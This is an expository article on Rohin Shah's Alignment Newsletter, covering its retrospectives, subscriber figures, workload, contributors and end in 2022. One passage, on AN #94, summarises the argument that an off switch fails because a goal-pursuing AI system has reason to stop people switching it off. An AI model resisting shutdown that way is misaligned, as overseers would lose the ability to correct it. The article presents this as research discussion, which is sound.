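# Rohin Shah's retrospectives on the Alignment Newsletter, and its second year (2019–2020)

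## The newsletter and the reviews its author wrote of it

The Alignment Newsletter (AN) was an email digest of research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want. Rohin Shah started it in April 2018 while he was a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. He sent the last issue in July 2022. He published two reviews of the newsletter, one in April 2019 after its first year and one in April 2021 after its third, and no review from 2020 is on record.

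The order of the posts is the best evidence that Shah wrote no two-year retrospective. Shah also posted each issue on LessWrong, a discussion forum, where Shah's index page, *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), lists AN #1 to AN #173. The one-year retrospective appears between AN #52 and AN #53, and the three-year retrospective between AN #144 and AN #145. The second anniversary fell on 9 April 2020, a day after AN #94 appeared, but the index has only ordinary issues from AN #93 to AN #97. AN #94 does not mention the anniversary, whereas a year later Shah titled AN #145 "Our three year anniversary!"

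Shah's wording in 2021 also suggests that he wrote no retrospective between the 2019 and 2021 reviews. He called the new post an update to the one-year retrospective, wrote that little had changed "since the last retrospective two years ago", and took his earlier readership figures from 2019. He admitted in the same post that he had forgotten the newsletter went fortnightly for a whole summer, but other people's records support this. The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, has an *Alignment Newsletter* topic page with a bibliography last edited ten days after the 2021 review came out. It lists the reviews of 2019 and 2021 and nothing between them.

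A full public review would almost certainly appear in at least one of these lists, though a private note to colleagues or a passing remark in an ordinary issue might not. Any subscriber count, survey result or plan credited to a "2020 retrospective" therefore needs a different source.

The two existing reviews are quite different. In the central part of *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), Shah tried to work out whether the newsletter's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, after announcing that he would "try and fail". He considered who might be reading it, what they might be gaining, what it required of him and what harm it might do, and he closed with a list of questions for readers. The 2021 post is shorter. Shah warned that it was "a lot less interesting than the last one", since not much had changed, and went straight to the details. On impact, he wrote only that he was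 as uncertain as before and still endorsed the earlier discussion. The 2019 review therefore remains the main statement of his case for the newsletter, even for readers interested in the later years.

### From a reading list to a public email

Shah had worked on AI safety for roughly six months when the first issue went out, judging by his later estimate that he had been doing so for a year and a half around the time of the first review. He had started his PhD in program synthesis, the automatic writing of computer programs, and moved to CHAI at the start of his fourth year, according to the biography accompanying his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment?*.

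The newsletter grew out of a CHAI seminar where someone suggested that the researchers take turns finding new papers and sending them to each other. Shah already had a system for finding papers for himself, so he volunteered to do it every time. He was also writing summaries for his own notes, and thought he could save his colleagues more time by including a short summary of each paper and explaining in what circumstances they should read it.

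The emails quickly proved useful, and Shah considered making them public, but he first kept them inside CHAI for a little under two months to find the obvious faults. He reasoned that people have a limited willingness to try new things, and that all new projects draw on it. After two or three failed alignment newsletters, readers would have been reluctant to sign up for another.

By the fourth of the five internal trial emails, Shah realized that he could not summarize every link he found, so he began sending some without summaries. He also sorted the entries into more categories. The first public issue went out on 9 April 2018 to two addresses, his own and a test recipient's. CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) describes the project as "incubated at CHAI during 2018", a period that began with the internal emails.

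At launch, Shah aimed only to give technical safety researchers a list of the week's relevant reading and help them decide what to open. Some of the opinions in AN #2, sent a week after the first issue, are little more than reading advice. Shah remarked that a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on what "AI alignment" means was short and readable, but that someone who had nodded along with the summary might not get much more out of it. His entries grew longer over the following year, until he intended some of the summaries to replace reading the paper. He wrote in 2019 that he did not know exactly why this had happened.

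### What an issue contained

AN #94, of 8 April 2020, is the issue nearest the newsletter's second anniversary and shows its mature form. It opens with links to the spreadsheet of all past summaries and to an audio version, which Robert Miles recorded. The Highlights section follows, with items that Shah thought most technical alignment researchers should know about; this issue has just one. The other alignment entries come next, grouped by subfield: agent foundations (the theory of what an ideal reasoner would be), learning human intent, handling groups of agents, forecasting, and miscellaneous. The last section, "Other progress in AI", covers machine learning research with no direct link to alignment, in this case a paper on robots that learn to move like animals. Shah included such work because he thought alignment researchers needed a good picture of how machine learning develops.

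Eight of the entries have a summary, and seven of those also have an opinion. Shah wrote seven of the summaries. A contributor credited as Zach wrote the eighth, on imitation learning, and its opinion. One post on decision theory appears as a link without a summary, a practice Shah had adopted during the trial at CHAI.

In the summaries, Shah tried to write only what a work's authors would accept as a fair account of it. He or another summarizer gave their own views in a separately labeled opinion, whether or not the authors would agree.

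One example is the highlight of AN #94, John Wentworth's post "Alignment as Translation". In Shah's summary, Wentworth argues that if AI systems come closer and closer to knowing everything, technology will no longer be limited by knowledge but by a lack of good interfaces, meaning ways for a person to specify what the system should do. Interfaces are hard because a person thinks in everyday concepts, while the system might run detailed low-level simulations in which those concepts don't appear. Wentworth holds that translating between the two without losing the meaning is the central problem of alignment. He considers several approaches that reduce the amount of translation needed, but none explains how to make the first translation, before there is any shared vocabulary.

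In the opinion, Shah writes that he likes this view but doubts that translation is *the* central problem. If bad translation were the main source of risk, he would favour a much simpler remedy, such as an undo button or an off switch, which would let people reverse what the system did after a misunderstanding and try again. He thinks this remedy fails because the system is optimizing for something. (The usual argument is that a system pursuing a goal has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off.) So for Shah the optimization matters at least as much as the misunderstanding. In well under a page, the entry gives a summary of Wentworth's claim that Wentworth could accept and a specific reason to doubt part of it.

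Some of Shah's opinions don't dispute the work he summarizes. Another entry in AN #94 covers a competition in which teams trained agents to obtain a diamond in the game Minecraft, with limited computing power, limited play and a set of human demonstrations. No team got the diamond, but one got as far as the iron pickaxe, the step before it. Shah wrote that he was surprised to see entries based on pure trial and error in the ranking at all. He also pointed out how far behind they were, which a busy reader would miss in a list of finishing places. The second-placed team, which only imitated human play, scored 42.41 points, while the eighth-placed team, which used only trial and error, scored 8.25. Elsewhere in the issue, Shah endorsed Asya Bergal's conclusions from interviews with researchers who were relatively optimistic about AI risk, and mentioned that he was one of the people interviewed.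 Such conflicts were bound to come up because he was summarizing a small field in which he worked.

### The spreadsheet behind the email

In the one-year retrospective, Shah asked readers to think of him as someone who maintains a giant spreadsheet of alignment papers and "incidentally also sends out a changelog of the spreadsheet every week". A changelog lists the changes in each new version of a piece of software. On this view, each issue of the newsletter lists the rows that Shah and his contributors have added since the last one.

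Each row of the newsletter's public spreadsheet holds one paper or post, with columns for its category, title, authors, venue, year, issue, summarizer, summary and opinion, and for whether it was a highlight. Shah built a private version before the first public issue to replace a document he used to track his reading. He also wrote a script that turned the rows into an email. The script stopped with an error if a row had an opinion but no summary, or if it did not recognize the summarizer's name. When the first outside contributor joined, Shah only had to add a column and change a few lines of code.

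The same script produced two editions of each issue. Shah put his strong criticisms of other people's work in an edition that only CHAI received, and the script removed them from the public one. The public opinions are therefore milder than his real views, at least in the period the 2019 review describes, which makes the spreadsheet an imperfect record of what he thought.

Shah suggested several uses for the spreadsheet beyond reading the weekly additions. A researcher starting a literature review could use the summaries in the relevant category to choose what to read in full. Someone who came across a new paper could search for its title first, and Shah expected most of his summaries to be more useful for this than the paper's abstract. Searching for a concept would bring up other writing on it, which he thought most useful for ideas from outside academia, where Google Scholar is little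 help. He consulted the spreadsheet a couple of times a week, often to check what he had thought of a paper. But he granted that he was better placed to use it than anyone else, since the categories were his own and he read far more than a typical researcher.

In 2019 Shah wrote that the spreadsheet lacked work from before 2018 and often left out good research on agent foundations, because he found it hard to understand. He would have liked a more comprehensive database of the field, but did not think summarizing everything was worth the effort. In 2021 he gave much the same advice as before, telling busy readers that they could skip the weekly email, keep the database open, and search it whenever they came across an interesting paper.

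### What Shah reviewed in 2020

In January 2020, Shah published a large review of the alignment field rather than of the newsletter. *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* covers public alignment research from 2019 and some from 2018. Its topics include the basic arguments for and against AI risk, value learning, robustness, methods for supervising systems more capable than people, and forecasts of AI progress. Shah selected from around 500 articles and linked to more than 300. The review appeared in AN #84 under the title "Reviewing AI alignment work in 2018-19".

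The review has a good deal in common with the newsletter. Shah again tried to explain each position in terms that its authors would accept, and he set his own opinions apart, this time in italics. Most of the articles already had summaries in the spreadsheet, so he sent readers there for more detail. He did not assess the newsletter in the review or discuss who read it, how much work it took or whether it was worth the trouble. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on alignment, described the review in its *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) as an "in-depth 2018–19 review of the field of AI alignment".

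In a comment on the one-year retrospective, a reader had proposed an occasional higher-level overview of which papers and trends had mattered most, partly to see whether Shah still agreed with his earlier judgments. Shah replied that he might write one every 25 issues or so. His review of the field appeared 31 issues later, though in the acknowledgements he credited Ben Pace, of the team that runs LessWrong, with suggesting it.

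Two other pieces from 2020 also review two years of research. On 15 April, six days after the newsletter's second anniversary, the Future of Life Institute (2020), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, released a podcast episode in which Shah and the researcher Buck Shlegeris discussed technical alignment work in 2018 and 2019. Shah's talk surveying two years of conceptual progress in alignment appeared on the EA Forum on 29 July.

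## What the subscriber figures show

Shah published full readership figures in both of his reviews, but no comparable set in the time between them. He took the first set on 5 April 2019 from Mailchimp, which sent the emails. In the table below, the open rate is the share of subscribers who open an email, and the click-through rate is the share who follow a link in it. Multiplying or dividing figures in the first three rows gives the last three.

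| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Open rate | just over 50% | about 39% |
| Click-through rate | 10–15% | about 4% |
| People opening each issue | about 450 | about 950 |
| People clicking in each issue | about 90–130 | about 98 |
| People clicking per 100 who open | about 20–30 | about 10 |

The subscriber list nearly tripled in two years, and the number of people opening each issue roughly doubled, but the number who clicked a link stayed near 100. The click figure is the least certain, because Shah gave a range in 2019 and warned in 2021 that the click rate varied more than the open rate.

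These numbers cover only email, so they leave out people who read the newsletter on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum or Twitter. One commenter on *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* browsed the newsletter on LessWrong without subscribing. In the same discussion, Shah wrote that many email subscribers only skimmed, and that he expected skimmers to far outnumber thorough readers.

### Why the rates fell

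Shah understood the 2019 rates to be very high for a mailing list. But he was wary of the comparison, because online shops have reason to send many emails even if few people open them, which could lower the typical rates.

The open and click rates had already slipped during the first year, while the total numbers of opens and clicks rose. Shah's main guess was that the most interested people had subscribed early, so each new subscriber was a little less interested than the last. People might also get bored and stop opening the emails without unsubscribing, but he thought this effect was negligible because the rates had held fairly steady for a few months. He acknowledged that he could be wrong, since newcomers who arrived by word of mouth might be unusually interested and make up for earlier subscribers who had stopped opening the emails. He wrote that he could have checked this with data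 on individual subscribers but didn't "care enough" to do so.

In 2021 he was still not too worried. He expected some people to lose interest over time and filter the emails or close them at once. He also pointed out that he had done nothing to publicize the newsletter, and guessed that publicity usually raises open rates because new subscribers are more likely to open what they get. He had two further explanations for the click figures. His summaries now explained more, so readers needed the originals less, and each issue covered fewer items, so it had fewer chances to catch someone's interest.

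The published figures are enough to test a small part of this. If people who opened an issue in 2021 had been as likely to click as those in 2019, the 39% open rate would have gone with a click rate of roughly 8–12%, but the actual rate was 4%. The drop in opens therefore explains only some of the drop in clicks, and people who opened an issue clicked a third to half as often as in 2019. Longer summaries, shorter lists of items, or a growing number of subscribers who open an email and immediately close it would each have this effect. Telling these apart would require comparing clicks on individual links, and Shah published no such comparison.

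The fall in the open rate is even harder to explain from totals, because two explanations fit the table equally well. Both assume that all 889 original subscribers stayed. If they went on opening half of their emails, the 1,554 people added since then would need an open rate of about 33% to bring the average down to 39%, which would mean the newsletter was attracting less interested people. If the newcomers opened half of their emails, the original subscribers must have dropped to about 20%, which would mean the newsletter was losing the interest of its early readers.

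### Seven weeks in the first year

Most of the first 889 subscribers joined in a few bursts. In a typical week, between 0 and 25 people subscribed, and Shah listed every week with more. The seven weeks he listed added 520 subscribers, or 58% of the total.

Two of the seven weeks came just after the launch. The announcement increased the list from 2 addresses to 141 between AN #1 and AN #2. Only seven more people joined before AN #3, and then 90 joined before AN #4. Those 90 probably also came because of the announcement, though Shah could not say why growth had paused.

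The largest later jump, from 412 to 524 subscribers between AN #16 and AN #17, came from a tweet by the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage on 23 July 2018 about his favourite newsletters. Another 29 people joined the next week, when LessWrong's editors featured AN #13 and the blog Slate Star Codex published a post that Shah credited with some of the growth. A further 37 joined the week after, which Shah put down to the lingering effect of this attention. At the end of October, Rosie Campbell's blog post about her favourite newsletters brought in 36 more.

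That leaves a gain of 77 subscribers between AN #14 and AN #15. Shah no longer knew the reason, though he thought he had known it at the time.

Outside these seven weeks, the list grew by about eight people a week. Shah had not tried to promote the newsletter after the launch, and in 2019 he was unsure whether he should. He considered it technical and written for insiders, since it assumed that readers already knew the basic arguments about AI safety. People who found it through publicity were unlikely to know them. But a few readers had told him that it was reasonably easy to follow, so he asked for advice on whether to advertise it on Twitter or to AI researchers.

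### Growth after the first review

Between April 2019 and April 2021, the newsletter gained about 15 subscribers a week, well above the rate for an ordinary week in the first year. Shah attributed all of this to organic growth, with no push for publicity. Word of mouth was therefore bringing in more subscribers than before, perhaps because there were more readers to recommend the newsletter. He did not give weekly figures this time, so it is unclear whether the growth was steady or came in bursts like those of 2018.

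Two documents from 2020 give some idea of what happened in between. *AI alignment with Rohin Shah* (Ben Gilburt and Shah, 2020), a podcast episode released on 11 March, included a biography of Shah that put the newsletter at "over 1600 subscribers". This is the known count closest to the second anniversary, which came four weeks later. It implies that the list had grown by at least 80% in eleven months, again by about 15 people a week.

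The second count comes from 30 September 2020, when CHAI's faculty director, Stuart Russell (2020), twice gave a figure of over 1,700 in *Progress Report*. If both counts were current, fewer than 200 people joined between March and September, and roughly 640 to 740 joined in the next six months. That is possible, but it is at least as likely that CHAI's staff reused a number from earlier in the year. The biography on CHAI's *Rohin Shah* page has a similarly outdated count. It lists his later job at Google DeepMind but still gives the newsletter's count as "over 600 subscribers", a mark it passed in the second half of 2018. Both 2020 figures are best treated as minimums of 1,600 subscribers by March and 1,700 by September.

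The March count is also relevant to Shah's guess that new subscribers open more of their emails. In April 2019, the newsletter was only a year old, so nobody had subscribed for more than a year. Two years later, up to two thirds of subscribers could have, since the list already had over 1,600 people in March 2020. If people do open fewer emails the longer they subscribe, the open rate would have fallen even if the newsletter was just as good and its newcomers just as interested.

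These counts come without open or click rates from 2020. The only evidence is Shah's remark a year later that, at the beginning of the pandemic, the open rate switched between under 20% and over 40% and was never in between. On a list of 1,600, that means either fewer than 320 or more than 640 people opened an issue. Shah did not know why. Readers' habits rarely change that sharply from one email to the next and then change back, so a fault in email delivery or in Mailchimp's count of opens seems more likely. Whatever the cause, the open rate of a single issue from that spring is a poor guide to how many people were reading the newsletter in its second year.

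Growth seems to have slowed after the 2021 review. The EA Forum's topic page on the newsletter carried a count of over 2,400 from April 2021. According to the page's edit history (Effective Altruism Forum, 2022), an editor raised this to over 2,600 on 29 December 2021 and removed the reference to Shah's review without adding a new source. If that number was current, the list had been growing by only four to seven people a week. Editors later changed the date beside it to March 2022 and then to May 2022, but did not change the number. They may have checked it each time and found fewer than 100 new subscribers, or only updated the date.

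### Who the subscribers were

Shah was surprised in 2019 to have 889 subscribers, because the field was much smaller. He thought that even if most technical safety researchers and most people working on AI strategy and policy had signed up, they would make up only 100–200 of the total. He guessed that some of the others were probably interested in AI safety without working on it full time. Some might be technical researchers who studied fairness, bias or ways of explaining a model's decisions, which the newsletter occasionally covered. The rest might be non-technical researchers who wanted a sense of what AI could do and how technical people were thinking about its safety.

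To learn more, he picked 25 subscribers at random and tried to find out who they were. He sorted them into rough groups, several of which refer to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe:

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Researchers with no publicly obvious interest in existential risk | 6 |
| Members of the existential risk community | 4 |
| Students | 3 |
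| People interested in AI and existential risk | 3 |
| AI researchers sympathetic to concerns about existential risk | 2 |
| People involved with AI startups | 2 |
| Could not easily be found | 5 |

Shah had met eight of the 25 and had heard of two more. He found it very hard to work out why anyone he did not already know had subscribed.

A sample this small gives only a rough picture of the whole list. The six researchers with no visible interest in existential risk are 24% of the sample, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 45%, or about 80 to 400 of the 889 subscribers. The same range applies to the six people who either belonged to the existential risk community or were AI researchers sympathetic to its concerns. The sample is consistent with Shah's estimate of 100–200 subscribers from the field, but also with twice as many. The five people he could not find add to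 the uncertainty, since they might belong to any of the groups.

In the comments on *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, a reader tried to explain the size of the list using figures from the effective altruism community. The community's annual survey got about 2,500 responses, and the reader guessed that between 10% and 70% of the community answered it, which suggested around 10,000 people in all. About 16% of respondents called AI risk a top priority, so perhaps 2,000 people in the community would. If half of them were considering a career in the field, that would be about 1,000 people, close to the newsletter's 889 subscribers.

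Shah replied that this was roughly plausible but did not match his experience. He would have estimated that 100–200 people were trying to enter the field, almost ten times fewer. (This group is separate from the 100–200 working researchers in his own estimate.) He acknowledged that many people he never came across might still subscribe, and that he and the reader might mean different things by a career in the field.

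The reader's estimate is less exact than its agreement with the subscriber count suggests. Using the full range of 10% to 70%, the same steps give anywhere from about 300 to 2,000 people, and that assumes the guess that half were considering a career is correct. Even if 1,000 is right, the reader's explanation for the match requires that nearly all of those people subscribe and hardly anyone else does. Shah's sample is evidence against this, because about a quarter of the people in it were researchers with no visible interest in existential risk.

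Shah did not report a new sample of subscribers in 2021. By then, at least 64% of subscribers had joined since his first sample, so the 25 people in it are weak evidence about who was reading the newsletter in its second and third years.

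## The hours, schedule and people behind each issue

The subscriber list grew with little effort from Shah, but he estimated in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* that each issue took him about 15 hours, or nearly two working days a week. Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks, who had both started writing summaries in the autumn of 2018, added two to five hours between them, and Shah put the total at 15–20 hours. The entries became more detailed over the year, but his own hours stayed about the same because Ngo and Hendrycks took on some of the summarizing.

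Shah would have spent part of this time reading and summarizing papers even without a newsletter. He called the rest "extra hours". At first these came to only four or five a week, because he wanted to read a lot of papers for his own benefit. A year later he was less inclined to, and the extra hours had risen to eight to ten a week, although he spent the same total time on the newsletter.

Shah put the year's total at 700–800 hours, of which 300–400 were extra. These totals are consistent with his per-issue and weekly figures. Fifty-two issues at 15 hours each come to 780 hours. If the extra hours rose steadily from 4–5 to 8–10 a week, they averaged 6–7.5, or 312–390 over 52 weeks. If they had risen all at once after the first ten weeks, they would total more like 380–470. Shah probably calculated his totals in much the same way, though, so the match doesn't confirm the 15-hour figure.

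The extra hours alone were about as many as Shah had spent on two research projects combined, including the papers, blog posts and talks. One project was about inferring what people want from how they have arranged their surroundings. The other was about learning people's systematic mistakes so that an AI system doesn't treat them as goals.

In *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), Shah estimated that producing the email took only around half an hour per issue, including proofreading and updating the database. Finding papers was becoming more of a problem. He relied on other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a site for sifting through new papers. By April 2019, Arxiv Sanity, his main source of academic work, was "basically not working any more", and Twitter kept showing him controversies instead of research. If this continued, he thought he might summarize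 academic papers that interested him, whether or not they were new.

Shah published no comparable figures for the second year. In 2021 he wrote only that he had put less time into the newsletter after new contributors joined. At 15 hours each, 42 issues would have taken 630 hours, but this estimate is probably too high because the 15-hour figure predates those contributors.

### How often the issues came out

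Shah's index has 52 issues from the first year, 42 from the second (AN #53 to AN #94) and 51 from the third (AN #95 to AN #145). The table below shows when the slow periods fell, using the dates of individual issues. The dates from 2022 are for the audio version, which may have come out a little after the email.

| Period | Issues | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 9 April 2018 to 18 April 2019 | AN #1 to #53 | 7 days |
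| 18 April to 5 August 2019 | AN #53 to #61 | 14 days |
| 5 August to 20 November 2019 | AN #61 to #74 | 8 days |
| 20 November 2019 to 8 April 2020 | AN #74 to #94 | 7 days |
| 8 April 2020 to 9 April 2021 | AN #94 to #145 | 7 days |
| 9 April 2021 to 23 January 2022 | AN #145 to #171 | 11 days |
| 23 January to 5 July 2022 | AN #171 to #172 | 163 days |
| 5 to 21 July 2022 | AN #172 to #173 | 16 days |

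Shah had reached AN #145 by the newsletter's third anniversary, and noticed that a strictly weekly schedule would have brought him to AN #157. About ten of the twelve missing issues fell in the second year, all of them before 20 November 2019. From then until the second anniversary, he sent out 20 issues in 20 weeks. The newsletter was fortnightly only in the first four months of its second year.

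The slow period began in the spring of 2019, although in 2021 Shah dated it to the summer of 2019. AN #53 to AN #57 came out about 12 days apart, and AN #58 followed 19 days later. In the first review, Shah admitted he had already fallen more than a week behind over the previous month or two.

He declined to call this a mistake. He treated the newsletter as a fairly important goal and tried to set aside enough time for it, but he wanted to be free to delay an issue when something more pressing came up. Promising an issue every week would have required him to be much more careful about what else he agreed to do.

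### Recruiting writers

In April 2019, Shah expected to fall further behind. There was much more he wanted to cover than a year earlier, especially since the Alignment Forum launched. Ngo and Hendrycks had helped, but he doubted he could keep delegating work this way, because coordinating people and maintaining quality were both difficult.

He saw some ways around this. Paying summarizers might attract people with more time, and the team could stay small. He could let anyone send in summaries, which might be easier to correct than to write, and write the opinions himself. Good written guides would help him train newcomers faster. But he preferred to summarize a smaller share of the research and add the papers he had not read to the spreadsheet as links. The newsletter was already so long that people probably didn't read all of it.

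Four months later he changed his mind, and on 21 August he published the call for contributors, which asked people to write both summaries and opinions, possibly for pay. He had a backlog of over 100 articles that he would probably want to send out. Issues later that year had around ten entries each, so the backlog was roughly what the skipped issues would have contained.

Shah had been giving the newsletter less time because other things seemed more important. He had become more optimistic about the rest of his work, and he found reading papers less useful than he had at the start. More research was also coming out. In April, he had written that he might expand the newsletter if he better understood what researchers gained from it, but in August he cited no new evidence about this benefit.

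Shah also wanted a wider range of opinions. He thought he had become worse at seeing posts from their authors' point of view because he now had idiosyncratic beliefs. He expected to do worse than before on an Ideological Turing Test unless he put in a lot of effort. In that test, someone tries to explain a position they disagree with well enough to pass as a supporter.

The terms of the call addressed part of his earlier worry about training and coordination. He looked for people likely to write at least 20 summaries, including four in the first month while they were learning. Experts in a rarely covered topic, such as formal verification (proving mathematically that software does what it should), could instead expect to summarize the relevant papers for at least six months. Applicants had until 6 September to send a sample summary and opinion, which Shah thought would take one to four hours.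 He believed he could get a grant to pay contributors, and thought it possible but unlikely that the paperwork and taxes would take up all the time he saved.

In the same call, Shah also advertised for a publisher to assemble the finished entries and send out the email. This would save him only half an hour of his 15 hours of work, so he needed the writers far more. But he hoped a publisher would also take on jobs he had never found time for, such as improving the design, testing different versions on readers and publicizing the newsletter. So many people expressed interest that he added a note saying he would be "shocked if none of them worked out".

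By 28 September, according to CHAI, the newsletter had eight active summarizers and a formal application process, and everyone who helped could choose to be paid. Georg Arndt of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford had taken over as publisher. Shah later wrote that he had taken on six new contributors, which matches CHAI's count of eight if Ngo and Hendrycks are the other two.

The new writers soon took on some of the summaries. In *[AN #74]: Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts* (Shah, 2019), sent out on 20 November, five contributors each wrote the summary and opinion for one item, on subjects from a fatal crash involving a self-driving Uber to a poker-playing program. Shah wrote the other four entries, but one was a correction to the previous issue and another advertised internships at CHAI. By AN #94, less than five months later, he was again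 writing most of the summaries, seven out of eight. Two issues are a small sample, and the contributors may have written more in the weeks around them. Still, they fit Shah's 2021 statement that nine people could in theory contribute, but more than half of them no longer wrote summaries and the others did so only occasionally.

Shah nevertheless thought the scheme had worked out "great". The newsletter had gone back to being weekly, he was spending less time on it, and training people had been even easier than he expected. Most of the new contributors had written a fair number of good summaries before they effectively left. He had expected to need new people from time to time, but by 2021 had decided not to look for them because he was covering fewer articles and choosing them more by his own view of the field. He was still happy to take on anyone who would commit to about 20 summaries.

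This is a reasonable verdict on the scheme as a way of saving time. The return of the weekly schedule within weeks of the call also supports it. The verdict is less convincing for Shah's other aim, stated in August 2019, of having the newsletter reflect more people's opinions. By 2021 he was describing a shift towards "a newsletter about my views", and he did not mention the earlier aim when he explained why the scheme had succeeded.

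The third year also suggests that he could manage a weekly newsletter without many regular contributors if he covered less. He sent out 51 issues that year and by the end was writing most of the content himself, which is close to what he had preferred in April 2019, before he recruited anyone. The contributors may have mattered most in autumn 2019, when he had a backlog of articles and had not yet narrowed his coverage.

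### A new design and an audio version

Shah complained in the first review that the newsletter was "a giant wall of text" and probably not much fun to read. He had sorted the entries into categories and broken them into more paragraphs, but he thought it needed a much more drastic change. He asked for a volunteer to improve it, on condition that the new design took no more than about half an hour of his time a week. Adding an image at the top would have been one easy step, and he invited suggestions for what it should show.

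The newsletter got its new design in March 2020, near the end of the second year and about six months after Arndt became publisher. Shah wrote a year later that it made the newsletter look much less like a wall of text. He gave no figures for its effect on readers, and any effect would be hard to detect in the open rates, which fluctuated wildly early in the pandemic.

Robert Miles recorded the audio version, which is a little older. He is a science communicator, and Spencer Greenberg interviewed him for Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021). An ordinary issue lasted about 15 minutes. AN #74 links to the recording, with a warning that it might not be up yet, so Miles had started by 20 November 2019.

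He may have started with that issue. The Podbean listing for the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* has 100 episodes, the same as the number of issues from AN #74 to AN #173. But some podcast feeds show only the latest 100 episodes, so earlier ones may be missing from the listing. The podcast was running by late autumn 2019, but it may have begun before then.

### How the newsletter ended

Before the launch, Shah had privately committed to writing the newsletter for at least six months, as long as most other people thought it was valuable. By April 2019 he had turned this into a rolling three-month commitment. He could decide to stop at any point, but would then carry on for three more months while he worked out what should happen to the newsletter.

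Shah thought it was bad for a project to run in "fits and starts" according to its author's motivation. People would at least learn something if a newsletter failed because nobody wanted to read about alignment, but if it failed because the author lost interest, they would learn nothing about whether the idea could work. He committed only to keeping the newsletter going, however, and still refused to promise an issue every week.

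According to the dates in Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, AN #171 came out on 23 January 2022 and AN #172 on 5 July. Issues had already become less frequent before this gap, averaging 11 days apart since the third anniversary.

In July 2022, Shah titled AN #172 "Sorry for the long hiatus!" He explained that he had been very busy and, "realistically", also a bit tired of writing the newsletter, so he lacked motivation. He intended to start again but did not think he could commit to a weekly schedule, and would see how often he ended up publishing. He had not planned to publish less often in 2019, when he treated the fortnightly issues as a problem and recruited people to fix it.

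AN #172 contains a survey, two prize offers and a long list of job advertisements instead of the usual research summaries. Shah felt he should have publicized them all earlier, but their deadlines had not yet passed. AN #173 followed 16 days later and returned to the usual format, with highlights on large language models from DeepMind, where he now worked. It is the last issue in his index.

The gap in 2022 was much longer than three months, and the newsletter ended soon afterwards without the announced final period Shah had described in 2019. He may have dropped the commitment by then, as he did not mention it in the 2021 review. Even so, the commitment had been meant to stop the newsletter from depending on his motivation, and he gave a lack of motivation as one of two reasons for the gap.

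Shah's apology in AN #172 comes closest to explaining why the newsletter stopped, although he still meant to continue when he wrote it. The index page has no closing notice, and its introduction still describes the newsletter as "a weekly publication".

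## What the summaries and opinions were worth to readers

Shah could estimate the hours he put into the newsletter but never had a good measure of what readers got out of it. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective*, he described five possible benefits. The first was that technical researchers would learn about parts of the field other than their own. The newsletter might also help newcomers build knowledge without a mentor, improve the reputation of AI safety among other AI researchers, and give people good reason to listen to Shah and CHAI in future. Subscribers outside the field might benefit too, but Shah knew so little about this that he counted it as zero.

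He considered the first benefit both the most important and the most uncertain. He thought it possible that the newsletter didn't broaden anyone's reading and that its only benefits were reputational. Reputation alone would not have justified his time, even ignoring his two co-writers' hours. But people in the field thanked him often enough that he concluded they must be getting something from it. His best guess was that they got a lot, which made the newsletter worth the time. He still saw a "non-negligible chance" that he would change his mind if he understood what the value was, and he was no surer in 2021.

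Thanks are weak evidence, because people who get little from a free email rarely write to say so. But the benefit to each reader did not have to be large. Shah's 300–400 extra hours in the first year come to 1.5 to 4 hours for each of the 100–200 subscribers he thought might work in the field, or about two to five minutes an issue. If the newsletter saved each of them that much time, after subtracting the time they spent reading it, the time savings alone justified his extra hours. This assumes that they all read every issue and that their time was worth as much as his.

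When a reader on the EA Forum suggested that editing the newsletter could become a full-time job, Shah replied that the newsletter would then roughly double in length and people would not read most of it. He also suspected that a full-time researcher like himself would do more good by doing extra research than by summarizing everything.

### Why Shah wrote both summaries and opinions

Shah called opinions "probably the key feature of the newsletter". He thought many authors tried harder to look impressive than to convey facts. Even honest authors write about ideas they consider important, so the literature as a whole is too positive. A researcher who did not do the work can help less involved readers judge how much it matters. Shah thought opinions also helped explain the success of Import AI and ChinAI, two other newsletters on AI. He wished he had studied Import AI more closely before the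 launch, because he might have seen the value of opinions and detailed summaries immediately instead of over a couple of months.

An entry in AN #56, from the spring of 2019, is a good example of such an opinion. It covers a paper arguing that machine learning researchers too often run experiments first and then invent a hypothesis to fit the results. The paper recommends that researchers register their hypotheses in advance. Shah welcomed the paper but thought it ignored how useful it is to try many things before forming a theory. He estimated that registering every study would slow experiments by a factor of ten to a hundred, and seriously doubted that the benefits would justify this. A reader from another subfield could not have got this objection from the paper.

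Shah could not give an outsider's view of his own work and had no easy solution to this. In AN #149 he summarized a paper he had co-written and gave no opinion on it, but he also gave none on two other pieces of research in that issue.

Shah wanted the longer summaries to be enough for anyone who did not need to understand the results in depth. For papers, he often aimed to write something more useful than the abstract, introduction and conclusion together. He thought researchers would not keep up with the field as well without the summaries.

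### Longer explanations of fewer articles

In his 2021 review, Shah divided his summaries into "advertisements" and "explanations". An advertisement describes the problem and the results so that readers can decide whether to read the paper. An explanation adds the main ideas behind the results, with examples and definitions of jargon, so that readers can learn those ideas without reading the paper. He believed he had moved from advertisements towards explanations. He had also written many more single-subject issues, which he regarded as the extreme form of explanation.

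In AN #56, Shah covered Translatotron, a system that turns speech in one language directly into speech in another. He wrote that older systems go through text and that Translatotron did not yet outperform them, but he did not explain how it worked.

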